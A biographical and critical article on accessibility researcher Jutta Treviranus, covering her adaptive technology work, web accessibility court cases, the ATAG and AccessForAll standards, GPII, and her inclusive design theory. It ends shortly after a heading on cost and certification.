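# Jutta Treviranus: her career from adaptive technology to inclusive design and the critique of AI

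## Early career and the founding of the Adaptive Technology Resource Centre, 1979 to 2000

Jutta Treviranus is a Canadian researcher in accessibility, the degree to which people with disabilities can use a product, service or website. She directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre (IDRC) at OCAD University, an art and design university in Toronto, where she is also a professor of design. She trained as an occupational therapist, moved into computing when personal computers were new, and in recent years has turned to artificial intelligence. Her official IDRC biography, *Jutta Treviranus*, lists her as chair of the Accessibility Standards Canada committee on accessible and equitable AI.

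Treviranus's early work was in adaptive technology, often called assistive technology. She founded the Adaptive Technology Resource Centre (ATRC) at the University of Toronto. A directory entry for the centre defined adaptive technology as hardware and software for people who have difficulty using information systems in the conventional way. Its examples were a mini keyboard, for someone with limited hand movement, and a screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud for someone who is blind.

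Most of the story of these years comes from Treviranus herself, and she admits that it changes. "Every time I tell it, I go further back," she told Matt May, then her graduate student, in an interview for his podcast *InEx*.

### Twelve students and a new machine

The account she gave May begins just after her first degree. McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, had 12 prospective students whose disabilities would make university study difficult, and her job was to work out how they could take part. She had no established method to follow, but she did have the personal computer, which was just reaching the market.

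The dates given for the start of Treviranus's career don't quite fit together. She has said she started in the field in 1979, but biographical summaries date her occupational therapy degree from the University of Toronto to 1981, which is too late for a job she took after graduating. She told May only that it was "late seventies, early eighties." One account ties the McMaster project to Bill 82, a 1980 Ontario law on special education. The law put its duties on school boards, not universities, but if it did prompt the project, the work can't have begun in 1979.

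Treviranus saw the computer as a "translation device." It could turn something visual into sound, or the reverse. It could also turn the one action a person controls reliably into all the actions a task requires. The machines of the time were easy to take apart, and she described unplugging the keyboard or the display and wiring in something else.

Switch scanning, a standard technique in the field, is an example of the last kind of translation. Suppose a student can press only one large button. A program displays a grid of letters and highlights each row for a second, from top to bottom. When the highlight reaches the row with the right letter, the student presses the button. The highlight then moves along that row cell by cell, and a second press picks the letter. The program sends the letter to the word processor as if someone had typed it. Cells can also hold commands, so the same button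 can save a file or turn on a lamp.

This method is slow. A letter in row *r* and column *c* takes about *r* + *c* seconds to select, so the top left corner takes two seconds and the bottom right takes twelve. If all the cells were used equally often, the average would be seven seconds, or between eight and nine characters a minute, compared with around 200 for an ordinary typist. Designers recover some of the speed by putting common letters near the top left corner and having the program predict what comes next.

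Treviranus worked on this kind of problem into the 1990s. With Nantais and Shein she published *A Predictive Selection Technique for Single-Digit Typing with a Visual Keyboard* (1994), on people who type with one finger and an on-screen keyboard. The OCAD University repository of her papers also lists *Mastering Alternative Computer Access*, from the same year, on "understanding, trust, and automaticity." It argues that an alternative way of controlling a computer should become as effortless as the speech or touch-typing it replaces. That standard is demanding for someone who scans, because they have to keep watching the highlight, while a touch-typist can forget the keyboard.

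### One accessible lab, or all of them

By her account, the University of Toronto recruited Treviranus in 1993 to set up an accessible computer lab. It had dozens of labs and wanted one that students with disabilities could use. "I thought this is all wrong," she told May. She took the job anyway, then went to the vice-president responsible for computing and proposed a research group that would make every lab accessible, so that students who needed a different way of using a computer would not have to go to one particular room.

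Treviranus says she wanted to call her group the Inclusive Design Research Centre from the beginning. The university had already settled on Adaptive Technology Resource Centre, because it wanted a resource centre rather than a research centre, and that name lasted until the group moved to OCAD University in 2010. She also says that she and her colleagues spoke of "inclusive design" from the start. In the one early document that bears on this, a press release of March 1996, the Adaptive Technology Resource Centre (1996) wrote of "adaptive technology" and "accessibility" but never of inclusive design. This is weak evidence against her memory, since a centre writing about a government contract would naturally use its official vocabulary.

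Sources also differ on when the centre was founded. Treviranus and the IDRC give 1993. The newsletter *Augmentative Communication News* reported in the spring of 1995 that the centre had opened in September 1994, and the Canadian National Institute for the Blind also gave 1994 when it honoured the centre in 2005. Both dates are probably right, with Treviranus counting from her appointment and the others from the centre's opening.

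In practice, the ATRC was something of a compromise between her plan and the university's. It had space in the Robarts Library, and CulturAll's *Adaptive Technology Resource Centre (ATRC)* describes a mix of research, teaching and "direct service to clients of all ages." Treviranus did not tell May whether the university's other labs all became accessible.

The 1996 press release shows her approach applied outside the university. Canada's Public Service Commission hired the ATRC to test how well adaptive technologies worked with web browsers. The staff were to write "how to" guides for users with disabilities, send the results to the makers of the browsers and adaptive products, and point out what to change. The commission awarded the contract without competition, partly because the ATRC could call on computer users with disabilities to do some of the testing. By then the centre was also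 working with the software company SoftQuad to build accessibility into a web page editor.

### A robot in the classroom and a map to touch

PEBBLES, short for Providing Education By Bringing Learning Environments to Students, was a pair of machines that let a child in hospital attend their own school. Treviranus developed it in the 1990s with Deborah Fels of Ryerson University and Graham Smith of the company Telbotics. One unit stood in the classroom and the other in the hospital (LeHo Project, *Pebbles*), and a video link connected them. The classroom unit was a robot that showed the child's face on a screen. The child used a controller like a video game's to turn the robot's head toward the teacher or raise its hand.

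The team thought carefully about the robot's appearance. Treviranus told May that for young children it was a "cute yellow blob" about their own height, and for high school students it was a sort of hanger they could put their own clothes on. The designers also worried about eye contact, a problem she thinks video calls still haven't solved.

*PEBBLES* (Weiss, Whiteley and colleagues, 2001) examines how one girl's use of the system affected her and the classmates, parents, teachers and hospital staff she dealt with. It reports a very positive effect on both children and adults, with the most dramatic effect on the girl herself. A study of one child can't show how often PEBBLES would help, or how much of the benefit came from the robot and how much from the extra attention. Two of the co-authors, Treviranus and Fels, had also helped build the system they were evaluating. The paper is best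 read as an illustration of the system's impact, which was its stated aim.

In a second project, Treviranus and her colleagues translated a grade 4 geography text into touch and sound, using a haptic device, which pushes back against the hand to imitate the feel of objects. Lines of latitude and longitude felt like elastic bands, and students could tell which way a river ran from the direction of the waves. As a student's hand neared a city, the city's noise grew louder and a "gravity well" drew the hand in. Pressing a key there played spoken facts such as the population. Treviranus told May that the experience "really hasn't been replicated," but this is her judgment of her own project, and she offered no test of how much the students learned.

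### Expert witness

By 2000 Treviranus also chaired the group that was writing guidelines for web authoring software at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets web standards. That year she gave evidence in an Australian case about the Sydney Olympics website.

Bruce Maguire, who has been blind since birth, read the web on a refreshable braille display, a device that turns screen text into a row of raised dots. In June 1999 he complained to Australia's Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission that the Sydney Organising Committee for the Olympic Games (SOCOG) had discriminated against him. William Carter, the commissioner who heard the case, set out the facts in his *Sydney Olympics 2000 Website Accessibility Decision* (2000).

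Many images and image links on the site had no ALT text, the written label that a braille display or screen reader presents in place of a picture, so Maguire could not tell what they were for. He also could not get from the schedule page to the index of sports. SOCOG's lawyers replied that he could type in each sport's web address, which Carter found "both unorthodox and cumbersome." The results tables, due to go online during the Games, would also be unreadable. A braille display reads straight across a table, so when the text in a cell runs over several lines, it comes out in fragments mixed with the neighbouring columns.

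SOCOG conceded the point about the results tables but argued that repairing them would be an "unjustifiable hardship," which Australian law accepts as an excuse. According to the Justice and Equity Centre's *Beating discrimination at the Sydney Olympics*, Maguire and his lawyers had engaged Treviranus and the Australian consultant Tom Worthington as experts to answer this argument. Worthington published his calculations in *Olympic Failure* (2000).

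| | SOCOG | Maguire's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Page templates to change | 1,295 | 357 |
| Time for each template | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
| Work for one person | 368 days | 15.5 days (Worthington) |
| New infrastructure | A$2.2 million | None |

At his usual daily rate, Worthington's 15.5 days came to A$29,450. He had to guess the number of templates because SOCOG and its contractor, IBM, refused to supply the figures, calling them commercially sensitive. He took the 204 pages that a search engine could find, assumed ten pages to a template, and estimated the results pages from the number of sports and events. His guess was too low, since he counted 28 sports and SOCOG had templates for 37. But even with SOCOG's own figure of 1,295 templates, his formula gives only about 38 days of work, at a cost of about A$72,000.

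Carter also recorded the experts' view that one experienced developer and five to ten assistants could bring the site up to Level A, the lowest W3C grade, in four weeks. This estimate helps their case less because it amounts to 120 to 220 days of work, not so far below SOCOG's 368, although it probably covers more than the repairs Maguire had asked for.

The larger disagreement was over the A$2.2 million that SOCOG said it needed to host a separate accessible version of the results. Treviranus testified that the existing site could be repaired without new infrastructure, with some short-term help for the team. She said that fixing the schedule page would take less than an hour and a half, and that if SOCOG had considered accessibility from the start, doing so would have added less than 1 percent to the site's development time.

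Carter found the evidence of both experts "impressive and convincing, in particular that of Ms Treviranus," and SOCOG offered little to counter it. SOCOG had hired its two expert witnesses only days before the hearing, and they relied on information from an IBM employee and SOCOG's chief information officer. The employee and the officer knew the site best, but neither testified, so they never had to defend their numbers under oath. The ruling is therefore better evidence of how badly SOCOG argued its case than of the exact cost of the repair.

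On August 24, 2000, Carter ruled that SOCOG had broken the law and told it to fix all the faults by September 15, the day the Games opened. SOCOG did not fully comply. Carter later awarded Maguire A$20,000, and the *Reader's guide to Sydney Olympics accessibility complaint* quotes his reasons, which focused on Maguire's "hurt, humiliation and rejection." W3C's *A Cautionary Tale of Inaccessibility* notes that Australian governments adopted the W3C's guidelines around the same time, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the case was why. Worthington complained that the new policy didn't specify a test or a level that sites had to reach, and he saw little sign that Australian companies were taking the legal threat seriously.

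Treviranus was later an expert in a similar case in Canada. Donna Jodhan, a blind consultant in Toronto, argued that the Canadian government's inaccessible websites violated her right to equality under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Justice Kelen (2010) of the Federal Court decided the case on November 29, 2010, and amended his judgment the following February. Some accounts wrongly call it a Supreme Court case. The evidence included the government's own audit of pages from 47 departments, all of which had failed its accessibility standard. The government appealed, and Justice Nadon (2012) gave the judgment of the Federal Court of Appeal on May 30, 2012. According to the Council of Canadians with Disabilities, Nadon, like Kelen, linked the violation of Jodhan's rights to the government's failure to monitor its sites, but found no legal basis for the lower court to keep supervising the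 repairs.

Treviranus's comment on the 2010 ruling, in the press report *Court orders Ottawa to make web sites accessible to blind*, resembled what she had told Carter ten years before: "the earlier we do it, the less it will cost."

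## Web standards and systems that adapt to the user, from the 1990s to the 2010s

The ATRC worked with SoftQuad on HoTMetaL, an early editor for HTML, the code behind web pages. SoftQuad's co-founder, Yuri Rubinsky, was strongly interested in people who can't use ordinary print. A recollection on Cover Pages, a website about markup languages, describes him proudly showing off a book produced in print and braille from the same computer files.

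The project, funded by the Canadian research network Canarie, aimed to build an on-screen keyboard into HoTMetaL so that people who couldn't type in the usual way could make web pages. The ATRC also advised SoftQuad on features that would help any author make pages that people with disabilities could read. The features appeared in version 4.0, which was the first commercial HTML editor to have them, according to the ATRC's account, now on the IDRC website.

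When an author inserted a picture, HoTMetaL prominently displayed the box for ALT text. For a complicated picture, the author could write a longer description in a second window, and the program created the file and linked to it. A built-in checker looked for faults and could fix some of them. A pop-up also warned authors when they added something seriously inaccessible, but only if they had set the prompts to "Strict."

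Harrison, Richards and Treviranus explained the reasoning for this in a paper from about 1998. Guidelines, checking tools and laws already existed, but they worked only if an author knew about the guidelines, wanted to follow them, could find instructions and had the skill to carry them out. If 70 percent of authors met each condition, and the four conditions were unrelated, only about 24 percent would meet them all.

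The paper attributed most inaccessible pages to "ignorance" or "laziness." But most people who made web pages used an authoring tool, meaning any software for making web content, and a growing share preferred it to writing code by hand. If the tool did the tedious work and prompted users for the rest at the right moment, it could reach people with "neither the knowledge or even the will" to make their pages accessible.

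HoTMetaL only partly met this standard, and Harrison and colleagues called it a work in progress. The ATRC had described the help system as perhaps HoTMetaL's most important feature, but the later paper argued that help files weren't enough because most authors would never look for them. The pop-up warning had the same weakness, because authors who knew to choose "Strict" were probably not the ones who most needed the warning.

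### Rules for toolmakers

W3C set up a working group on authoring tools in December 1997, according to its *Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines Working Group (AUWG) Charter*. Treviranus chaired the group, and W3C's *Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines Working Group (ATAG WG)* page still listed her as chair when the group closed in November 2015. She was the first-named editor of W3C's *Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines 1.0*, published on February 3, 2000, and one of three editors of *Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines (ATAG) 2.0*, published on September 24, 2015.

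ATAG 2.0 has two parts. Part A requires that people with disabilities be able to use the authoring tool itself. A basic requirement is that an author can operate every function through a keyboard interface, without having to time individual keystrokes. The only exception is for functions that depend on the path of a movement, such as freehand drawing. The rule also helps people who never touch a keyboard. For example, a student who scans with a single switch relies on software that sends keystrokes to the editor, so the student can't use an editor that needs a mouse.

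Part A also covers the view an author works in, which may have to differ from the finished page. In W3C's *Authoring Tools Accessibility Guidelines CG Meeting* (2026), Treviranus explained that a blind author can create a visual page while working with a completely different view of it. The idea came from working group members who had that experience. If an editor underlines a spelling mistake in red, for example, a screen reader has to be able to find the underline.

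Part B covers what the tool produces. It relies on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), W3C's separate standard for web pages. If a tool lets an author break a WCAG rule, the tool must offer a check for that rule. An editor that inserts images should check for missing ALT text, and a video editor that handles text tracks should check for missing captions. Part B also requires all such features to be on by default, which addresses the weakness in HoTMetaL. Both requirements belong to Level A, the lowest grade.

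Without the author's help, an authoring tool can produce proper headings, supply accessible templates and keep captions attached when a file changes format, but it has more trouble with meaning. The same photograph of a bridge might illustrate an engineering lesson or a holiday advertisement, and each use needs a different description. Version 1.0 of the Authoring Tool Accessibility Guidelines therefore ruled out automatically generated descriptions. It allowed tools to reuse an old description only if the author confirmed it or the picture's function was certain, as with a search icon. Version 2.0 allows automatic repairs under certain conditions.

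Requiring authors to add ALT text doesn't ensure that the text is useful. Hidde de Vries, who used to work for the maker of a content management system (software for running a website), told a W3C group about one system that won't save a page until its images have ALT text. Some people then type nonsense, so the page passes the check without helping blind readers. The claim that authors needn't be experts is therefore convincing for a page's structure, but less so for its image descriptions.

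Only one of the available studies tests the idea directly, and it offers modest support. *Influence of Web Content Management Systems in Web Content Accessibility* rated six widely used systems against ATAG, then rated city council pages made with them against WCAG. The systems that followed ATAG more closely had more accessible pages, but the study found no direct correlation between the two sets of results. Six systems are too few for a firm conclusion, and councils that care about accessibility may also choose better systems.

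### Why few tools followed

ATAG has had far less influence than WCAG. W3C's *Authoring Tool Accessibility Conformance Evaluations*, from the early years of version 1.0, noted that only a few evaluations had been done. In late 2015 Phill Jenkins of IBM pointed out that W3C was still sending readers to a list of reviews dated 2002. The list didn't include WordPress, Joomla or Drupal 8, none of which existed in 2002.

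Version 2.0 did better, at least among systems whose developers work in the open. W3C's *More Accessible Web Authoring with ATAG 2.0* named Drupal, DeFacto CMS and the course platform edX among the tools that had implemented the guidelines or were doing so, though some of these efforts may have been very partial. Drupal's developers later evaluated it against both parts of the guidelines. The developers of Wagtail, another content management system, have published audits of two versions and call ATAG the most relevant standard for such tools. These are the makers' own assessments, but they list failures as well as passes, which makes them more useful than a general promise.

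Treviranus gave her explanation for ATAG's poor take-up in November 2025, in the chat that accompanies W3C's *Meeting Minutes* (2025). She wrote that some tools had implemented ATAG, "showing it wasn't so difficult," but that there was "powerful resistance to implementing by influential parties." She didn't name them. She added that WCAG had the support of a growing industry that checks and repairs websites, while ATAG had no such industry behind it. This second point is easier to believe, because a firm that makes money repairing inaccessible pages has little reason to promote tools that would prevent them.

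Two weeks later, people who had worked on authoring tools gave a less favorable account, recorded in W3C's *Authoring Tools Accessibility Guidelines CG Meeting* (2025). De Vries thought ATAG was too big. Its first requirement for a web-based tool is to meet WCAG, so a company has to meet a second full standard as well. Some requirements are also hard to measure. One is to "help authors decide" whether a possible fault is real, and he said it was unclear when a company had helped enough. Mike Gifford, who works on accessibility in Drupal, said Drupal was very difficult to evaluate against ATAG because so much depended on judgment.

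Gifford also blamed the buyers. He had seen many calls for bids, and almost none mentioned ATAG. Those that did wanted its benefits "for no additional price." Another member, Charles Hall, noted that no law had required it. Governments have, however, written WCAG into their rules for public websites. A toolmaker could sell to a customer who was legally required to publish accessible pages and leave the customer to make them accessible.

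The members who had tried to apply ATAG are more convincing than Treviranus about how difficult it was. A few successful tools show that toolmakers can meet the requirements, but not that doing so is easy. The members also all supported accessibility, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

W3C launched the new group that September to update ATAG and deal with AI (W3C, 2025). Treviranus, who takes part in it, told the group in May 2026 that AI was now involved in making well over half of web content, though she gave no source, and that human and AI authoring were "not easily separable." Hall had argued earlier that only the box where a person types a request counts as an authoring tool. De Vries disagreed because an AI system can add or remove headings in its output, and readers have to use the result.

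The companies selling these tools still fall short of Part B. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) points out that a provider's report that its editor is accessible doesn't show whether the content made with it is. Of the specialized authoring tools it examined, three (Genially, Canva and HeyGen) explicitly advertised features to help make that content accessible. Genially treats the accessibility of published material as a responsibility it shares with the creator, whereas the ATRC had assumed that many creators wouldn't do their share.

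### AccessForAll: matching a person to a resource

Barry Feigenbaum, a member of the W3C group, objected that an author who describes a picture doesn't know whether the reader will spend ten seconds on it or ten minutes, and that one description can't suit both. He wanted the software that presents the page to adjust it to the reader.

Treviranus had been working since the early 2000s on AccessForAll, a set of standards that describe a person's needs and a resource's properties in matching terms so that software can pair them. It began at the IMS Global Learning Consortium, which writes technical standards for education. IMS published a specification for the learner's needs in 2003 and one for the resource in 2004, and Treviranus co-wrote a guide to the first and an overview of the second. She then became lead project editor of the international version, ISO/IEC 24751, which came out in 2008.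 Its first part sets out the framework, the second covers the person's needs and the third covers the resource.

Suppose a deaf student opens a recorded lecture. The video has no captions, but someone else has made a caption file and stored it separately. In simplified form, the system has three records to work with:

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Student's needs | Replace sound with captions, in English |
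| Video | Uses sound and vision |
| Caption file | Replaces the sound of this video with captions, in English |

The software first compares the student's record with the video's. Because the video uses sound and the student has asked for a replacement for sound, the software then searches for a file that belongs to this video, replaces its sound and takes the form the student asked for. The caption file meets all three conditions and is in the right language, so the software plays it with the video.

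In general, a resource suits a person if there is a replacement they accept for every form of content they need replaced. If the lecture also showed diagrams and the student were deafblind, the student would need text that a braille display could present instead of on-screen captions, along with a description of the diagrams. When the system can't find a complete match, it can look for another resource on the same subject or report what is missing.

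This idea of accessibility differs from WCAG's. The lecture video still fails WCAG after the match, but the student can follow the lecture. The person who made the video does not have to supply the captions. A teacher, a library or another student can add them years later.

The student's record lists what the student needs to use the material, in this case captions, and doesn't mention deafness. This is less intrusive and more useful than a diagnosis. Another deaf student, whose first language is a sign language, might ask for a signed version instead, and a hearing student on a noisy bus might want the same captions as the first. ISO/IEC 24751 treats disability as a mismatch between what a learner needs and what the learner gets, so a person can have a disability in one lesson but not in the next.

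Leaving out the diagnosis doesn't fully protect privacy, however. Anyone who sees a request for captions in every course can make a good guess at the reason. A request for a braille display gives away even more. The problem is worst for people with an unusual combination of needs, because the combination may be enough to identify them, and they are also the people with the most to gain from a system that adapts. A well-designed system can reduce the risk by keeping the record under the person's control and passing on only the settings that a particular task requires. It can't remove the risk, since the system has to know that a student wants captions in order to supply them. (Similar risks come up in Treviranus's later work on AI.)

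The time needed to describe every resource is a bigger practical obstacle. If a school has 5,000 items and each takes three minutes to describe, the job takes 250 hours, not counting any time spent making captions. An item without a record may be suitable, but the software can't identify it as such. The natural solution is to have the authoring tool write the record, since it can already detect whether the author has attached a caption file. That puts the burden back on toolmakers, who had been slow to take up ATAG. Matching also can only find captions that exist, so a deaf student gains very little from a flawless description of a video that nobody has captioned.

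The part of AccessForAll that describes resources has lasted better than the part that describes people. In 2013, Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that search engines use to interpret web pages, adopted terms based on the resource descriptions. Publishers can use these terms to state whether a work depends on sight or hearing and whether it has features such as captions. The accessibility standard for EPUB, the common e-book format, uses the same terms. Readers can then check a book before buying it, but in most shops they still have to match books to their own needs, which AccessForAll was designed to let software do.

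### GPII: the same settings on every device

The Global Public Inclusive Infrastructure (GPII) extended this idea from learning materials to any device. Treviranus's main partner was Gregg Vanderheiden, an engineer who directed the Trace Center at the University of Wisconsin. Their centres had already worked together on A-Prompt, a software module that companies could add to their HTML editors to check and repair pages. Vanderheiden and Treviranus set out the plan for the GPII in *Creating a Global Public Inclusive Infrastructure* (2011), and she became co-director of Raising the Floor International, the organisation behind it.

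They complained that assistive technology cost too much, served too few people and often stopped working when mainstream technology changed. A person who had set up one computer also had to start again on the next. GPII was to have three parts: a way for people to find out which settings suit them, a way to carry those settings between devices, and shared tools and components that would make accessible products cheaper to develop.

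A person with low vision might try several displays at home and settle on large text and strong contrast. When they identify themselves at a public library computer, it fetches these preferences, changes its settings to match, and changes them back when they leave. The ATRC had built something similar in the early 2000s with Web-4-All, which kept a person's preferences on a smart card for use at public computers.

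The difficult step is translating a user's preferences into each product's settings. Captions are much the same everywhere, but "strong contrast" may be a single switch on one computer, a choice of six colour schemes on another and unavailable on a ticket machine. GPII needed a common way to express each preference and a rule for converting it for each product. It also needed manufacturers to let outside software change their products' settings.

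Public money paid for much of GPII's development. The European Union funded Cloud4all (2011 to 2015), which focused on carrying preferences between devices, and Prosperity4All (2014 to 2018), which focused on tools and a market for developers. The US Department of Education also supported the work. The projects produced working software, but GPII did not become the universal layer its name implied, and people still can't expect an unfamiliar ticket machine to adapt to them.

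Raising the Floor did release Morphic, a free program for Windows and Mac computers. It puts a bar on the screen with buttons for functions such as larger text, stronger contrast and reading aloud. Most of these functions are already in the operating system, but many people who need them never find them there. Morphic can also carry a person's setup from one computer to another. It is useful but much smaller in scope than GPII, since it works only on computers that have it installed, not on "any device."

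The plan's design probably contributed to its weak take-up by industry. Users gain little from storing their preferences until many devices can read them, and manufacturers gain little from making devices that read them until many customers have stored theirs. Large technology companies could avoid this problem by carrying some accessibility settings through their own accounts. That helps a customer who buys everything from one company, but not someone who has to use whatever computer the library has.

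## The Inclusive Design Research Centre and its graduate program, 2010 to 2026

In 2010 the ATRC left the University of Toronto for OCAD University and became the Inclusive Design Research Centre. Treviranus gave her reasons in *The three dimensions of inclusive design* (2018), her doctoral thesis at University College Dublin. She was looking for a university that would let her teach in a new way. OCAD had only recently become a university. It had a studio tradition that suited students with their own goals, it hadn't yet adopted very large classes, and its faculties hadn't yet divided up every subject outside art and design.

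By 2018 Treviranus thought pressure to resemble established universities was turning OCAD into a "bad copy" of them, and she admitted she had "grossly underestimated" how strongly higher education resists change.

The new name went with a broader subject. The ATRC had worked on disability. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's *What is inclusive design?* extends the field to language, culture, gender, age and other kinds of human difference. Disability has remained central to Treviranus's work, though, partly because it has no firm boundary. She told May that it means being different enough from the norm "that things aren't designed for you." As in ISO/IEC 24751, disability depends on the situation. She points out that in a power cut, people who never learned to get around without sight are the ones who can't find their way out of a building.

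Treviranus also heads the Inclusive Design Institute, a research centre shared by several universities and colleges in the Toronto region. The institute brought in researchers from outside OCAD, including staff of SMARTlab, the Dublin group where she did her doctorate. The SMARTlab staff helped supervise the first master's students when OCAD had too few specialists of its own.

### A degree that starts with unlearning

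Treviranus founded the Master of Design in Inclusive Design in 2010, according to her official biography from the Inclusive Design Research Centre, but she says she launched it in 2011. The program was probably founded in 2010 and took its first students the following year. In an article from the centre's 23rd year, about 2016, she wrote that a new class had arrived in each of the past six summers, which puts the first class in 2011.

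Treviranus planned for classes of no more than 24 students, as mixed as possible in age, gender, culture and previous field of study. She wanted as many of them as possible to have faced barriers to education. A class might include a retired judge, a blind journalist, a refugee grandmother from Iran and a choreographer who dances in a wheelchair. Students were to learn largely from one another and work on real problems, and teachers would not rank them on a single scale.

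The two-year degree opens with a two-week course called "Unlearning and Questioning," in which students examine their own assumptions and the university's. When the topic was Canada's poor record on innovation, for example, they began by asking what innovation is for and whether the usual measures of it make sense. Treviranus says that the students with the best academic records nearly always find the course hardest, while those who struggled elsewhere often excel. This is only her impression of her own students, but it is plausible, since people poorly served by the usual rules should find it easier to question them.

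Before enrolling, May had been W3C's staff contact for the authoring tool group while Treviranus chaired it, and in 2017 he started the inclusive design practice at the software company Adobe. His podcast, *InEx*, was his major research project for the degree. He published full transcripts for people who prefer to read, and licensed the interviews so that anyone can share them.

One of his guests, Chancey Fleet, described growing up with pictures that textbook publishers and other sighted people had chosen for her. She never had a direct path "from my curiosity to an image being under my fingers." She objected to having no say in which pictures she got, a problem publishers could not have fixed just by making better ones. The interview with Treviranus is less searching, which is unsurprising because she is also the interviewer's adviser.

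### One size fits one

Treviranus's theory asks three things of designers, which she calls dimensions:

- Treat each person as unique and changeable, and design for that variety.
- Work openly, and design together with people of many perspectives, including those who can't use the current design or have trouble with it.
- Remember that every design has to work inside larger systems, which will react to it.

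Universal design, which the architect Ron Mace named, seeks one design usable by as many people as possible. Mace's group published seven principles for it in 1997, among them "flexibility in use" and "low physical effort." Treviranus supports the idea but thinks that applying it to buildings requires compromise. A front door has one width and one handle, so when people's needs conflict, the rarest needs usually go unmet. Software can give each user a different design, an approach she calls one-size-fits-one. AccessForAll and GPII were attempts to put it into practice.

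Her conditions are that the adaptable version has to be the ordinary version, for the same reasons of cost and compatibility that led to GPII, and that the system should also help people learn what suits them. She adds that the best fit may be uncomfortable. A student needs work that is nearly too hard, and a news service fits readers badly if it shows them only what they already believe.

Her approach is closer to universal design than the two slogans suggest. She once described it as universal design "with a number of provisos." She disagrees more sharply with a group at the University of Cambridge that also calls its method inclusive design. The Cambridge method began with physical products. A company picks a target market, estimates how many people each feature would exclude, and sets a goal, such as a product that 95 percent of adults aged 16 to 70 can use. Treviranus objects that this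 makes things worse for the remaining 5 percent. She also distrusts the surveys used for the estimates, because they badly undercount cognitive disabilities, which few people report.

She accepts that much of this disagreement comes from what each group designs. A company can update an app every month, but it can't reshape a kettle after selling it. Even in software, one-size-fits-one still requires compromise, because someone has to choose the default settings and many people never change them.

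### The human starburst

Treviranus uses a picture she calls the human starburst to explain why designs fail some people. Each dot in the picture is a need, and the closer two dots are, the more alike the needs. About 80 percent of the dots are in the central 20 percent of the space, and the other 20 percent are scattered over the rest, so the centre is about 16 times as dense as the area around it.

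People in the centre can share a design because their needs are similar. People at the edge differ from one another as well as from the centre, so a design that suits one of them may be useless to the next. Treviranus therefore opposes designing for a category such as "blind users." One blind person reads braille, while another doesn't but has enough sight to use pictures as landmarks.

Treviranus has given two accounts of where the picture comes from. In This is HCD's *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), a podcast interview, she described an "informal ad hoc data set" that she has collected since 1979 by asking almost everyone she meets what they need to thrive. In her thesis, the data are anonymous preference records from research projects, including Web-4-All. She plotted measurable preferences, such as contrast and speech rate, in three dimensions. She then used text analysis to plot needs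 without numerical values, such as captions, and got the same shape. She calls this data set large but doesn't say how many people it covers. Both accounts may be true, but neither gives enough detail to reproduce the plot.

There is also a problem of method. Whether a need for captions lies further from the centre than a need for slow speech depends on how the researcher scores them. And the 80/20 split depends on the number of people. Take the simplest case, with two unrelated needs that each follow a bell curve on the same scale, and draw the outer edge through the most unusual person. The circle that holds the central 80 percent of people then covers a share of the space of roughly

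ln 5 / ln *n*

where *n* is the number of people. For 100 people the share is 35 percent, for 3,000 it is 20 percent, and for a million it is 12 percent. So an ordinary bell curve can produce Treviranus's figures, and she says herself that the starburst looks like several bell curves plotted around each other.

The figures are therefore best taken as a rough illustration. Her argument about design doesn't need them to be exact, because under any of these splits the people far from the average have few close neighbours. However, when she plotted one person's needs at a time in the thesis, people with disabilities had needs all over the space, including the centre, so someone can be very unusual in one respect and ordinary in others.

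### Designing with the people left out

In design thinking, a method popular in business, a team studies users, comes up with many ideas, and narrows them to one winner through rounds of testing. Treviranus objects to the narrowing. When a workshop votes with sticky notes, an idea that only one person needs gets one vote, however badly that person needs it. She told This is HCD that the people she works with tend to lose these votes.

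She is also wary of personas, which are invented typical users, and of exercises meant to give designers empathy. She told May that it is "such hubris" to think we can know exactly what someone else feels. She wants users themselves on the design team from the start, as equals.

Her reasons come from her early work. She knew children who learned a form of Morse code in kindergarten because the timing of one movement was all they could reliably control. She also worked with a couple who learned a new way of writing almost every month as the husband's illness took away his abilities. People like these have already solved problems most designers have never faced, and they have no reason to defend a design that doesn't work for them.

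Treviranus calls the process the "virtuous tornado". A team starts with people the current design excludes, designs something with them and tries it out. The team then asks who is still missing, brings those people in and repeats the process. Each round widens the design, as a tornado's funnel widens.

Suppose a city is redesigning a street crossing. Blind pedestrians join the design team, which adds a sound that signals when to walk. In the next round, a deafblind pedestrian can't hear the sound, so the team adds a button that vibrates. In the third round, someone who walks slowly joins, and the team lengthens the crossing time. In the tornado, the team keeps all three ideas instead of choosing one, as it would in a contest.

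That works because the three features are compatible. Treviranus reports an objection from Alan Newell and colleagues at the University of Dundee, who found that people with different disabilities can have conflicting needs. At the crossing, a signal loud enough for one person may be painful for another. Her usual answer is to give each person their own settings, which is convincing for a phone but much less so for a shared street crossing.

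The design process can also shut people out, because teams rely on sticky notes and sketches that a blind colleague can't use. Treviranus's team records every decision and its reasons in an accessible wiki, but she admits the team often has to improvise.

Treviranus describes her thesis as a test of the framework, but her own centre, its students and its partners did most of the testing. She chose not to set out a hypothesis or use statistics because she believes that standard research methods hide the people at the edge. She published the framework in blog posts, and the readers who responded mostly sent congratulations. This is good evidence that people find her ideas useful, but it can't show that her process produces better designs than another would.

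### The systems around a design

Treviranus's third dimension treats society as a "complex adaptive system," whose parts keep adjusting to one another, so that a change in one place can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Her example is Cary, a student who uses a switch and a head movement to work an on-screen keyboard. He needs all his class materials in a digital form he can control. His teacher can provide them only if the school supports digital textbooks, which depends on the school board's purchasing rules. If only the teacher changes, they have to do all the extra work, and the arrangement may end when they leave. A change in the board's rules gives every student books that teachers can update and translate.

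She also visited a school that was proud of its "fully accessible" exams. A student who used a single switch showed her one. It met every WCAG requirement, but answering a question could take him 30 selections on the on-screen keyboard. At seven seconds a selection, the average in the earlier scanning example, that is three and a half minutes on top of the time needed to work out the answer.

Treviranus calls this a "cobra effect," after a story in which British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them for the bounty. The comparison is a little unfair to the school, because following WCAG hadn't made the exam worse. But the school took compliance as proof that the student could sit the exam on fair terms when he couldn't.

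### Cost, completion and certification

Treviranus concedes that her process takes longer at first but argues that it saves money later. In her view, a design made only for users with typical needs soon requires patches, first for the people it left out and then for everyone else as their circumstances change, until the system becomes too brittle to keep.

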